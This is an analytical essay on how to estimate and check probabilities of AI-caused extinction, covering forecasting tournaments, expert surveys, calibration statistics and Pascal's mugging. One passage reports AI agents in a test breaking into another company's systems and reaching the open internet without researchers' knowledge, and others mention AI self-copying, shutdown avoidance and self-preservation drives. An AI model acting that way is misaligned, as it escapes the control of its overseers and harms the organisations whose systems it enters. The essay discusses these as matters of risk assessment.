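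The difference remained after Hoga and Lehmann compared each person's forecasts with that person's other forecasts and adjusted for topic. It could still have another cause, such as people overestimating how often dramatic things happen. Either way, this is some of the best evidence for the critics, because it shows that experienced forecasters gave probabilities that were too high for events without a fixed date. But the evidence comes from forecasts of ordinary events, and the calibration curve covers only forecasts between 1% and 99%.

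A different mistake, checking forecasts of sudden events before the forecast period ends, can make the forecasts look too low. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published earthquake probabilities for California over the next 30 years. In 2019 earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, in an area where the survey had given less than a 10% chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, warns against counting this as a failure yet. Anyone who checks the forecasts before 2038 will see the earthquakes that came early, but places that have had none could still have one before the period ends.

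The effect can be noticeable even with few events. Lehmann looked at 2,018 events on Metaculus, of which only 35 had happened while their deadlines were still in the future. Including those 35 raised the observed frequency by about 1.5 percentage points. People could make the same mistake with AI by remembering the milestones that arrived early and ignoring forecasts whose deadlines have not passed.

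Prediction markets provide a further but limited check. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), which is mainly about software for building statistical models, examines 178 resolved markets on Polymarket. For the 160 priced at 55 cents or less on the dollar, the prices implied that 60 events would happen, and 50 did. Bettors are known to overpay for long shots, which could explain the gap, but so could luck. In the lowest of the ten price groups, though, events happened more often than the prices implied. A few dozen markets are too few to show whether events priced at 1% happen 1% of the time.

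Tiny estimates are also doubtful because of how people form them. Psychologists have found that people give too much weight to very small probabilities when a question draws attention to them, and otherwise tend to ignore them. A survey about human extinction may therefore raise people's estimates, while people who aren't asked might give the danger too little thought.

### How many cases a small probability needs

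Suppose an event has never happened in n comparable, independent cases. If its probability is p in each case, the chance of seeing no events is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as an upper limit on the probability, with 95% confidence.

With 300 cases and no events, the upper limit is 1%. Lowering it to 0.1% would require about 3,000 cases without an event, and a single event would raise it to about 0.16%. Even if all 500 or so questions in the Good Judgment Project had been about comparable rare events and none had happened, the limit would still have been about 0.6%.

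Checking whether a probability is too high or too low also takes a lot of data. If a forecaster correctly gives 1,600 independent events a 1% chance each, about 16 should happen, but luck alone could easily make the number anywhere from 8 to 24. The test can therefore detect only errors larger than about a factor of two in either direction. With 100 such events, the expected number is one, and none will happen about 37% of the time. In that case, a forecaster who gave each event a 0.1% chance would score better, despite being wrong by a factor of ten.

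Comparing two forecasters is only slightly easier than measuring a probability. Suppose one says an event has a 0.38% chance of happening and another says 3%, roughly the gap between superforecasters and AI experts on extinction by AI in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. If the event doesn't happen, the likelihood ratio in favor of the first forecaster is 0.9962/0.97, or 1.027. Someone who had trusted both equally should then raise the probability that the first is right from 50% to 50.7%.

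About 113 independent events of this kind would have to fail to happen for the evidence to favor the 0.38% forecast over the 3% forecast by 20 to 1, because each non-event favors the lower forecast by a factor of only about 1.027. By comparison, seven non-events are enough to favor a forecast of 20% over one of 50% by the same margin. If the rare event happened even once, that would favor the 3% forecast by a factor of about 8 (3/0.38) and cancel the evidence from about 78 non-events. Even if 0.38% were exactly right, there would be about a one in three chance of at least one event in 113 cases.

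The cases also have to be independent. A forecaster could give 113 different AI disasters a low probability because of a single belief, such as that AI systems will always need human operators. If none of the disasters happens, that mostly tests the one belief, so it's much weaker evidence than 113 independent successes. Using unrelated events, such as earthquakes, epidemics and coups, would avoid this problem. But a good record on those events would show only that the forecaster handles small probabilities sensibly, not that they understand AI.

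Forecasts of nuclear war illustrate the problem. In 1997, Tetlock asked his participants how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The proliferation specialists gave an average of 11% over the next 25 years, and the others gave 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists got the better scores. Yet the likelihood ratio in their favor is only 0.89/0.82, or about 1.09.

If a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the specialists' average Brier score would have been worse than the others', at 0.85 compared with 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues describe it as a logical truth that an unexpected disaster will discredit the top forecasters if they considered it less likely than other people did. For the next 100 years, the two groups gave almost the same probability, about 40%, so even complete trust in the specialists would have changed little.

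Extinction forecasts are even harder to calibrate because they concern a single case. Only survivors can score them, so the best score anyone can receive goes to a forecast of 0%. Hoga and Lehmann found the opposite incentive on Metaculus, where people gain from predicting that something will happen early. Neither the Brier score nor the logarithmic score can give forecasters an incentive to report their honest probabilities if they know that one of the two outcomes will never be scored.

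These difficulties don't favor low estimates over high ones. A superforecaster who says 0.38% and a researcher who says 10% both lack a track record at that level, and decades without a catastrophe would be little evidence for one estimate over the other. The defenders are right that people can learn calibration and that scoring can identify the best forecasters of ordinary events. That is a reason to listen to those forecasters about catastrophe, especially if they explain their reasoning, but it is much weaker support for their exact numbers.

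### Substitutes for waiting

Researchers have proposed several ways to test forecasters without waiting for a catastrophe. One is to ask them to predict smaller events of the same kind, as in the project Harford describes. There might eventually be enough smaller AI disasters to measure forecasters' calibration.

The weakness is the step from small disasters to large ones. Suppose two forecasters with excellent records both give a 10% chance of an AI disaster that kills at least a thousand people by 2050. One thinks 1 in 100 such disasters would go on to kill everyone, and the other thinks 1 in 10,000 would. Their estimates of the chance of extinction by this route are 0.1% and 0.001%, and their records can't show who is right. Researchers can estimate how quickly asteroid impacts become rarer as they get larger, but with AI, a small disaster might even reduce the risk of a large one by frightening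 governments into acting, or a system might avoid causing harm until it could cause a great deal.

Forecasters can also predict early warning signs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, since nobody can be calibrated on artificial general intelligence directly. Karger and his co-authors prefer groups of indicators that are closely related to the long-term outcome but not to each other, so that each one adds information. In 2015, for example, experts chose three signs that would suggest rapid advances in AI were on course to disrupt white-collar work by about 2040.

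But researchers would need cases in which extinction happened to know how closely a sign is related to it. Without them, they have to rely on experts' opinions about which signs matter, and Karger and colleagues concede that they have no objective way to check whether those experts choose well. A forecaster could therefore predict every sign correctly and still misjudge how likely those signs make extinction.

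Conditional questions are meant to make that connection explicit. Karger and his co-authors illustrate this with invented numbers. They suppose a 50% chance that AI will do well on a test of software engineering by 2030. If it does, the chance of world economic growth above 15% a year by 2045 is 45%, and the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070 is 20% with such growth and 8% without it. If AI does badly on the test, the chance of such growth is 10%, and the chance of catastrophe is 5% with it and 1% without it.

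A forecaster who accepts these numbers should give a catastrophe a 13.4% chance if AI passes the test (0.45 × 20% + 0.55 × 8%) and a 1.4% chance if it fails. Before the result, the overall estimate is 7.4%. In 2030 other people could check the forecast about the test and whether the forecaster moved to one of those two figures.

Karger and his co-authors choose useful questions by dividing the difference between the average estimates in the two cases by how much forecasters disagree within each case. A question about the software test would score well, while one about whether the Red Sox will win the World Series would score close to zero. But the score measures how much forecasters expect to learn from an answer, which they could all be wrong about. If AI passed the test, nobody could check whether the right estimate was 13.4% or 2%.

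The most unusual proposal, reciprocal scoring, rewards people for predicting other people's forecasts. Organizers divide highly accurate forecasters into two teams that can't communicate, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. Organizers can score these predictions within days, even for questions about 2100. If each team expects the other to study the question carefully, its best strategy is to do the same. In an experiment that Karger and his co-authors cite, people who predicted each other's forecasts were often as accurate as people who predicted the event itself.

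That experiment used questions whose answers researchers could soon check. Nobody knows whether the method works as well for events decades away, and the teams might settle on an obvious number instead of investigating. Even teams that work hard can agree because they share a mistake. Two teams that both give a median of 0.4% for extinction will receive perfect scores whether the evidence supports 4% or 0.004%.

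## What forecasting tournaments found about catastrophe

People who forecast ordinary questions well may not forecast extinction well, but researchers can still compare their forecasts with those of specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, did this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 people made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts, mostly from universities, research labs and think tanks.

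### The tournament and its results

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts on their own, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organizers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated again before submitting new individual forecasts.

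The organizers couldn't pay people for being right about 2100, so for dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant predicted the forecasts of both experts and superforecasters. Participants could also win prizes for explaining their reasons well, which gave them a motive to persuade each other.

An event counted as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and as extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Ord's "existential catastrophe" is a broader category than extinction. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reported these median forecasts for AI:

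| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

On the AI questions, the institute uses "domain experts" to mean only the AI experts, which excludes the tournament's other experts, such as pandemic specialists. The 3% is therefore the median of only 29 people. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the tournament put the chance of extinction by AI this century near 3%, without mentioning the 88 superforecasters, whose median was about one-eighth as high.

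The median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 1% chance of extinction, while the median domain expert gave 20% and 6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe (4%) almost twice as likely as one caused by AI, but gave nuclear extinction only a 0.074% chance.

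Dividing the extinction median by the catastrophe median gives a rough estimate of how likely each group thought an AI catastrophe was to kill nearly everyone. This is about 18% for superforecasters and 25% for AI experts, compared with about 2% for superforecasters on nuclear war. So the two groups mostly disagreed about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity. Some teams doubted that AI could kill nearly everyone, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. But this argument can't explain most of the gap between the groups, which is nearly as wide for catastrophe as for extinction.

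The institute found that experts and superforecasters differed most on AI and least on nuclear war, in percentage points. The two gaps are similar when measured as ratios. A reader commenting on the announcement noted that domain experts gave nuclear extinction a 0.55% chance, 7.4 times the superforecasters' estimate, and the ratio for extinction by AI is 7.9. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and biological risks, so some of the disagreement seems to be about how dangerous the world is in general.

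### Why so few people changed their minds

After four months of discussion, neither side had changed the other's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians carefully weighing clues about the distant future. They think participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely when no result was likely to embarrass them. As support, they report that the people most convinced of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the long term but not about the short term. The same people overestimated how high other participants' long-term forecasts of AI risk would be.

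The lack of movement in the forecasts is weaker evidence against the participants than it seems. Two careful Bayesians with very different priors would also stay far apart if the arguments they exchanged had likelihood ratios near 1, and people who have thought about AI risk for years may have already heard most of the arguments. The pattern in the long-term forecasts is better evidence, although someone who expects the danger to come from much more powerful systems would also make ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100.

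Some participants gave more mundane explanations in the comments on the institute's announcement. One said that a single forecast about pandemics took about 90 minutes, and that feedback often arrived more than a week later, when they had forgotten the details. Their dozen teammates were mostly anonymous. Another participant doubted that comment threads suited such complicated topics and had wanted to arrange calls. In addition, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters left early.

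The payments may have been too weak an incentive to improve the forecasts. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Alexander points out that few people will work hard to decide between 0.4% and 3% for a tiny amount of extra money or credibility. But he doesn't think this is enough to dismiss the result.

The forecasters with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of extinction by AI. The 16 best-scoring superforecasters gave a median of 0.088%, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. The five best-scoring AI experts gave 0.24%, less than a tenth of their whole group's figure. If people who understand others' views are also better at forecasting the distant future, this is a reason to prefer the lower estimates. But Hadshar argues that superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who are a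 small community and have often discussed forecasts with each other. The two groups predicted the experts' answers about equally well.

### The forecasts that people can now check

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

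Both groups underestimated AI on four questions. Three were about language models' scores on standard tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and understanding long texts (QuALITY). The fourth was about AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems did this in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

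| Result by 2025 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The two averages cover only these four questions, but quoted without the rest of the report, they can suggest that experts were far more accurate in general. Experts gave each result between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, these ratios would multiply to a likelihood ratio of about 65 in the experts' favor. But all four results reflect the same rapid improvement in AI, so the evidence is probably much weaker than that.

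Forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake about AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and domain experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tons that year, while superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and domain experts 600,000. The domain experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in each field, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about these two technologies.

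The median of many people's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But individual participants, on average, did no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that predicted current trends would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Someone who always predicts no change can get an excellent score this way but will still miss the rare occasion when the world changes completely.

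The institute also divided participants into four groups by short-term accuracy and compared their views on long-term risks. Accuracy had almost no correlation with any of those views, and none of the correlations was statistically significant, so the best short-term forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the worst. Outside the tournament, Metaculus and Samotsvety, the forecasting team whose record Alexander praised, have both given higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, as a reader of the original announcement pointed out. In the comparison Hadshar published, Metaculus put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1.9%, five times the superforecasters' median.

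### What underestimating AI implies about extinction

If superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, their estimate of extinction risk might be too low for the same reason. A survey of participants after the tournament gives some idea of how much too low. It asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070, meaning cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labor or transform the world as profoundly. The first column of figures covers only people who answered both the survey and the original question, so it differs from the medians above.

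| Group | Extinction by AI by 2100 | Extinction by 2100, if AGI exists by 2070 | Extinction by 2200, if AGI exists by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.225% | 1% | 3% |
| AI experts | 2% | 6% | 7% |

Assuming AGI more than quadruples the superforecasters' estimate. Even a superforecaster who became certain of AGI by 2070 would therefore go only to about 1%, which is half of what the experts said before assuming anything. The gap between the groups shrinks from a factor of nine to a factor of six, so a faster timetable explains some of the disagreement but not most of it. It shrinks much more, to a factor of about 2.3, when the deadline moves to 2200. (The wording also changed slightly, because the survey asked about human extinction without giving the threshold of 5,000 survivors.)

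This calculation corrects only the date at which AGI arrives. Superforecasters may have missed the benchmark results because they are generally reluctant to predict sudden change, and the same reluctance could make their 1% too low. But an AI that can pass a mathematics test would kill people only if several other things also happened. A forecaster could have been badly wrong about the olympiad and still be right that governments would keep AI away from weapons, or that engineers would learn to control it. The resolved questions provide no evidence about which of these two possibilities is true.

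### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried participants

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out what caused the disagreement. It recruited 11 people who thought AI was unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were worried about it. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The worried participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Members of that movement try to do as much good as they can, and often work on AI risk.

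The skeptics and the worried participants spent eight weeks reading background material, arguing online and talking on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. Over that time the skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even this small movement was partly due to outside events, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

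The institute considered four explanations. The first was that people hadn't listened to each other, but each group could summarize the other's arguments well, which was evidence against this.

The two groups might also have disagreed because they expected different things to happen soon. The participants searched for questions that would be answered by 2030 and change people's forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics would become more worried if the answer was yes, and the worried group would become less worried if it was no. But the median pair of participants were 22.7 percentage points apart, and the institute expected the answer to narrow that gap by only about 1.2 points.

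For at least half the participants in each group, some question was at least 5% to 10% as informative as learning from an oracle whether AI would cause the catastrophe. The institute's example is a worried participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. Their estimate would fall sharply, to 6.2%, if a certain event happened, but they give that event only a 20% chance. Otherwise, their estimate would rise to 29.7%.

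The skeptics said that real-world demonstrations would persuade them more than theory would. According to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr republished in Greek, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running the test. Hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. This is at least the kind of evidence the skeptics had asked for, although it falls far short of an AI that copies itself and can't be shut down.

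The institute found more of an explanation in the groups' different expectations about the long term. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the worried group. But when the institute asked in what year AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future, the worried group's median was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

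The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or make people very unhappy (below 4 out of 10 on average). The forecasts for 2100 used a narrower definition, which counted only extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that left a large population and a rich economy wouldn't count. One reader of the report thought extinction was about a fifth as likely as an extremely bad outcome, so the choice of definition can make a good deal of agreement hard to see.

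The last explanation was a difference in worldview. The skeptics tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly. The worried participants started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and feared the same for humans once AI became much more capable. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Critics say nobody can choose between these two reference classes on the evidence, and the two groups still disagreed about which to use after eight weeks of discussion.

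The skeptics took the risk seriously. One considered a 1% risk high, and another thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance.

### How the wording of a question changes the answer

People who are unsure of an answer may take hints from the question. The institute found an example of this when it surveyed 912 college graduates, and titotal quotes the results in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median chance of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, similar to the experts' 6% and 3%.

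In a follow-up with people from the same sample, the institute first mentioned the chances of some unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. It then asked people to give their estimates in the form "1 in X". The median estimate was now 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI, down by factors of 750,000 and 600,000 respectively.

This looks like anchoring, in which people adjust their estimate toward a number they have just seen. The example of death by lightning may have made people think of tiny probabilities, while a percentage scale suggests answers between 1 and 99. The experiment doesn't show which version biased people more, and it changed the format and the examples together. A reader suggested pairing the percentage question with mostly very unlikely examples, such as death by lightning, and the "1 in X" question with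 more common ones, such as a die landing on five. If the "1 in X" answers were still much lower, the format would be responsible.

An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, since most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times weaker would change an estimate by a factor of several hundred. In that case, both the 0.38% and the 3% would be unreliable. Critics who call the experts' figures inflated can point to the percentage format, but the experiment also undermines very low figures, because lightning strikes are not evidence about AI.

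titotal also shows a survey in which AI experts gave the chance of extinction within five years. Their answers ran from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 billion, a range of ten billion to one. Guesses about most other quantities have natural limits. Someone who has no idea how many people live in Tanzania still knows that the answer is more than 10,000 and less than a billion or so, but a small probability has no such lower limit.

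Trying to avoid overconfidence can lead someone to exaggerate a danger. titotal imagines a man called Ed who knows nothing about volcanoes and has to estimate the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a huge eruption in the next 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's is too high by a factor of about 700. This kind of modesty leads to overestimates only when the true probability is very low. If the volcano had been about to erupt, 5% would have been far too low.

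Individual errors can also spread. In another of titotal's examples, a respected thinker guesses 5% for some new threat, a few readers adopt a similar number, and the community comes to regard 5% as the moderate position. If the first guess had been 0.1%, the community might have settled on that instead. In either case, people surveyed in the community would give similar estimates because they had been influenced by the same person's guess.

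### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys reach many more people than tournaments, but respondents spend much less time on each answer and aren't rewarded for accuracy. Richard Hanania discusses a December 2024 survey of AI researchers in which the median chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment was 10%. A quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, with some as high as 100%. In a chart of experts' answers from 2022, he found estimates of extinction by 2100 spread fairly evenly between 0.1% and 100% on a logarithmic scale. He concludes that there is no expert consensus for outsiders to defer to, as they normally would.

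The median of 10% is more than three times the probability the AI experts in the tournament gave for extinction, but disempowerment is a broader outcome, because people could be permanently powerless under an AI and still survive.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tried to explain the spread. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading conference in the field. Only 111 (10%) replied, so the people who cared most about the subject could have had a large influence on the results. Most of the safety researchers also came from Field's own fellowship program.

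Respondents fell into two clusters. One saw future AI as a tool that people could switch off, and tended to think catastrophic risks were overstated. The other saw it as an agent that would develop its own drives, such as self-preservation. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought those risks were overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Someone can hold both views by worrying about a danger while thinking other people exaggerate it.

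The least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation, because these help with almost any goal. Field infers that communicating such concepts better would be a good place to start. But a lack of worry could also explain the lack of knowledge, since people who find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it. Field also found that the most worried respondents knew slightly less about the practical side of machine learning.

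### Expert panels and AI forecasters in 2026

The difference between definitions is even larger in two recent studies of experts. In June 2026, researchers at MIT published the views of 272 experts from 37 countries, collected in three anonymous rounds using the Delphi method. The panel gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM. The most dangerous was AI systems acquiring dangerous capabilities, with a 21.5% chance, according to Qazinform's *What catastrophes could AI cause by 2030?*.

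These figures are thousands of times higher than the superforecasters' 0.01%, but the MIT study counted an outcome as a catastrophe if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A bad enough cyberattack could qualify without killing anybody. Carlsmith compares a trillion dollars to six Hurricane Katrinas, which would make $100 billion less than one Katrina.

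The Forecasting Research Institute more recently asked experts about AI catastrophe using the tournament's stricter threshold, the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly. If progress by 2030 is rapid, the estimate for 2030 rises to 1%. The institute describes the overall increase as roughly fivefold.

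Experts who assume slow progress thus give almost the same figures for 2050 and 2100 (1% and 2%) as the superforecasters did in 2022 (0.73% and 2.13%). Five times the slow-progress figures would be 5% and 10%, close to the 5% and 12% that AI experts gave in 2022. This suggests that expectations about the pace of AI could account for much of the original disagreement about catastrophe, a larger share than the survey after the tournament implied for extinction. But the forecasts from 2022 came from different people, and anyone asked about slow and rapid progress side by side can see that the researchers expect two different answers.

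Tetlock's Automatic AI Risks Outlook uses AI systems, not human forecasters, to estimate the chances of AI disasters of increasing size. According to Harford, they put the chance of the largest disaster, in which AI kills a tenth of the world's population, at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%, more than twice the 3.85% that superforecasters gave in 2022.

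AI forecasters cost little to run, so researchers can ask them the same question in a hundred different wordings and measure how much the answer changes. That would be an advantage after the experience with the college graduates. It is well established that AI forecasters are good at ordinary questions, but Alexander reports that they did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before he wrote.

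It is also unclear how much language models' estimates depend on human ones. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* quotes the managers of a forecasting benchmark, who found that several models copied market forecasts when these appeared in the prompt. GPT-4.5 submitted the exact market value for 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an interest in pointing this out, and GPT-4.5 is an old model. But people have published so many estimates of the risk of extinction that the training data of a model trained on the internet probably includes them. If the model's estimate resembles the human ones, it may be repeating them rather than reaching a similar figure independently.

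### Alarmed experts or slow generalists

One explanation for the gap in the 2022 tournament is that people who already worried about catastrophe were more likely to become experts on it, or to give up months to discuss it. Of the experts, 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A reader of the announcement suggested that joining a forecasting tournament is normal for a superforecaster, while an expert who joins and stays is probably unusually open to strange ideas. The reader proposed recruiting academics who don't work on existential risk, to see what equally unusual volunteers would say without the professional interest. The experts' higher estimates for nuclear extinction also fit this explanation, since people who are already worried about catastrophe should give higher estimates for every danger.

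Selection through effective altruism can't be the only explanation, because many AI researchers recruited in other ways are also worried. Field cites a survey of thousands of NeurIPS authors by the research group AI Impacts, in which roughly 40% gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10% chance. But such surveys have a different selection effect, since they include only people who choose to reply.

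The other explanation is that superforecasters earned their reputation on questions where little changed, and learned to expect that. Their 2.3% forecast for the olympiad is the strongest evidence for this, and the skeptics of 2023 named slow change as their starting assumption. But that assumption has usually been a good one, as the success of the "no change" rule and the disappointing price of hydrogen show. An expert who expects a revolution in every field will be wrong more often than right.

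Neither explanation fits all the evidence. The head of the Forecasting Research Institute says in a comment on *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty* that superforecasters and experts have so far been relatively aligned on AI's contribution to biological and cyber risks. If superforecasters simply refused to take AI seriously, they should disagree with experts about these nearer dangers too. The two groups disagree about outcomes that nobody has observed, where each has to rely on its prior.

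Selection probably accounts for part of the experts' higher estimates for every risk, and the superforecasters' caution accounts for some of their mistakes about AI. Correcting for both would raise the superforecasters' estimates and lower the experts', but nobody has measured either effect well enough to say by how much. The next large group of questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If it happens, it will favor the experts by nine to one on the pace of AI. It would do much less to settle the argument about extinction, because the skeptics of 2023 already expected very powerful AI this century and still put the danger at about one in a thousand.

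## Acting on a probability that nobody can check

Governments and donors have to decide what to do about AI before anyone settles the right p(doom), and doing nothing is also a decision. The standard method is to compare expected values. The expected value of an action is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 people has an expected value of 10 lives, the same as saving 10 people for certain.

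Large stakes can make up for a small probability in this calculation. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains why he joined the advisory panel of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute, although he is not an expert and doesn't know how worried to be. Jacob Tsimerman, who is setting up the institute, thinks an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more good than mathematics. But Gowers writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

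That is correct if he means 0.1 percentage points, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%, because 0.001 × the 8.2 billion people alive is 8.2 million. If he means a thousandth of a 10% risk, the answer is 820,000.

The calculation uses the amount by which the institute would change p(doom). The size of the risk only limits how large that change can be, since a risk of 0.05%, Fodor's estimate, cannot fall by 0.1 percentage points. Two people who put the risk at 1% and 10% could agree that the institute would lower it by 0.1 percentage points. But the change is even harder to estimate than the risk, because it depends on what mathematicians will discover and whether AI companies will use it.

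Suppose the institute costs $50 million, and other charities could save 10,000 people with the same money. If Gowers's figure is right, the institute saves 820 times as many people in expectation. If the true reduction in risk is a thousand times smaller, it saves 8,200, slightly fewer than the other charities. Nobody can say with confidence whether a new research institute will reduce the risk by one in a thousand or one in a million.

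Counting future generations makes the case for the institute look strong again. If extinction would prevent a thousand future lives for every person now alive, reducing its probability by one in a million would save about 8.2 billion × 1,000 / 1,000,000, or 8.2 million, lives in expectation. Even a reduction of one in a billion would save 8,200. But an increase of one in a billion would do equal harm, and the institute might cause one if its theorems helped companies build powerful systems sooner. The decision would then depend on whether a minute effect was good or bad. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* takes this reasoning to an extreme. A stranger in a pub asks for a free pint, relying on the infinitesimal chance that an everyday action will affect humanity's long-term future.

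### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky described the original problem in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and says he will otherwise use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation, 3^^3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) with about 7.6 trillion layers. The number 3^^^^3 is vastly larger still, yet it takes only six characters to write. A prior that favors short descriptions therefore lowers the threat's probability by far less than the number of victims raises its stakes.

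In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) retells the story as a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which contains enough money to buy one happy day. In return, he promises to use magic to give Pascal an extra 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has such powers and will keep his word. The expected gain is therefore 100 happy days in exchange for one, so Pascal hands over the wallet. His arithmetic is correct, and none of the quantities is infinite.

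A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggests that the possibilities cancel out, because paying might be as likely to cause the deaths as refusing. Another replies that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. With stakes this large, even a tiny difference between the two probabilities is enough to determine the choice, so most proposed solutions change some other part of the calculation.

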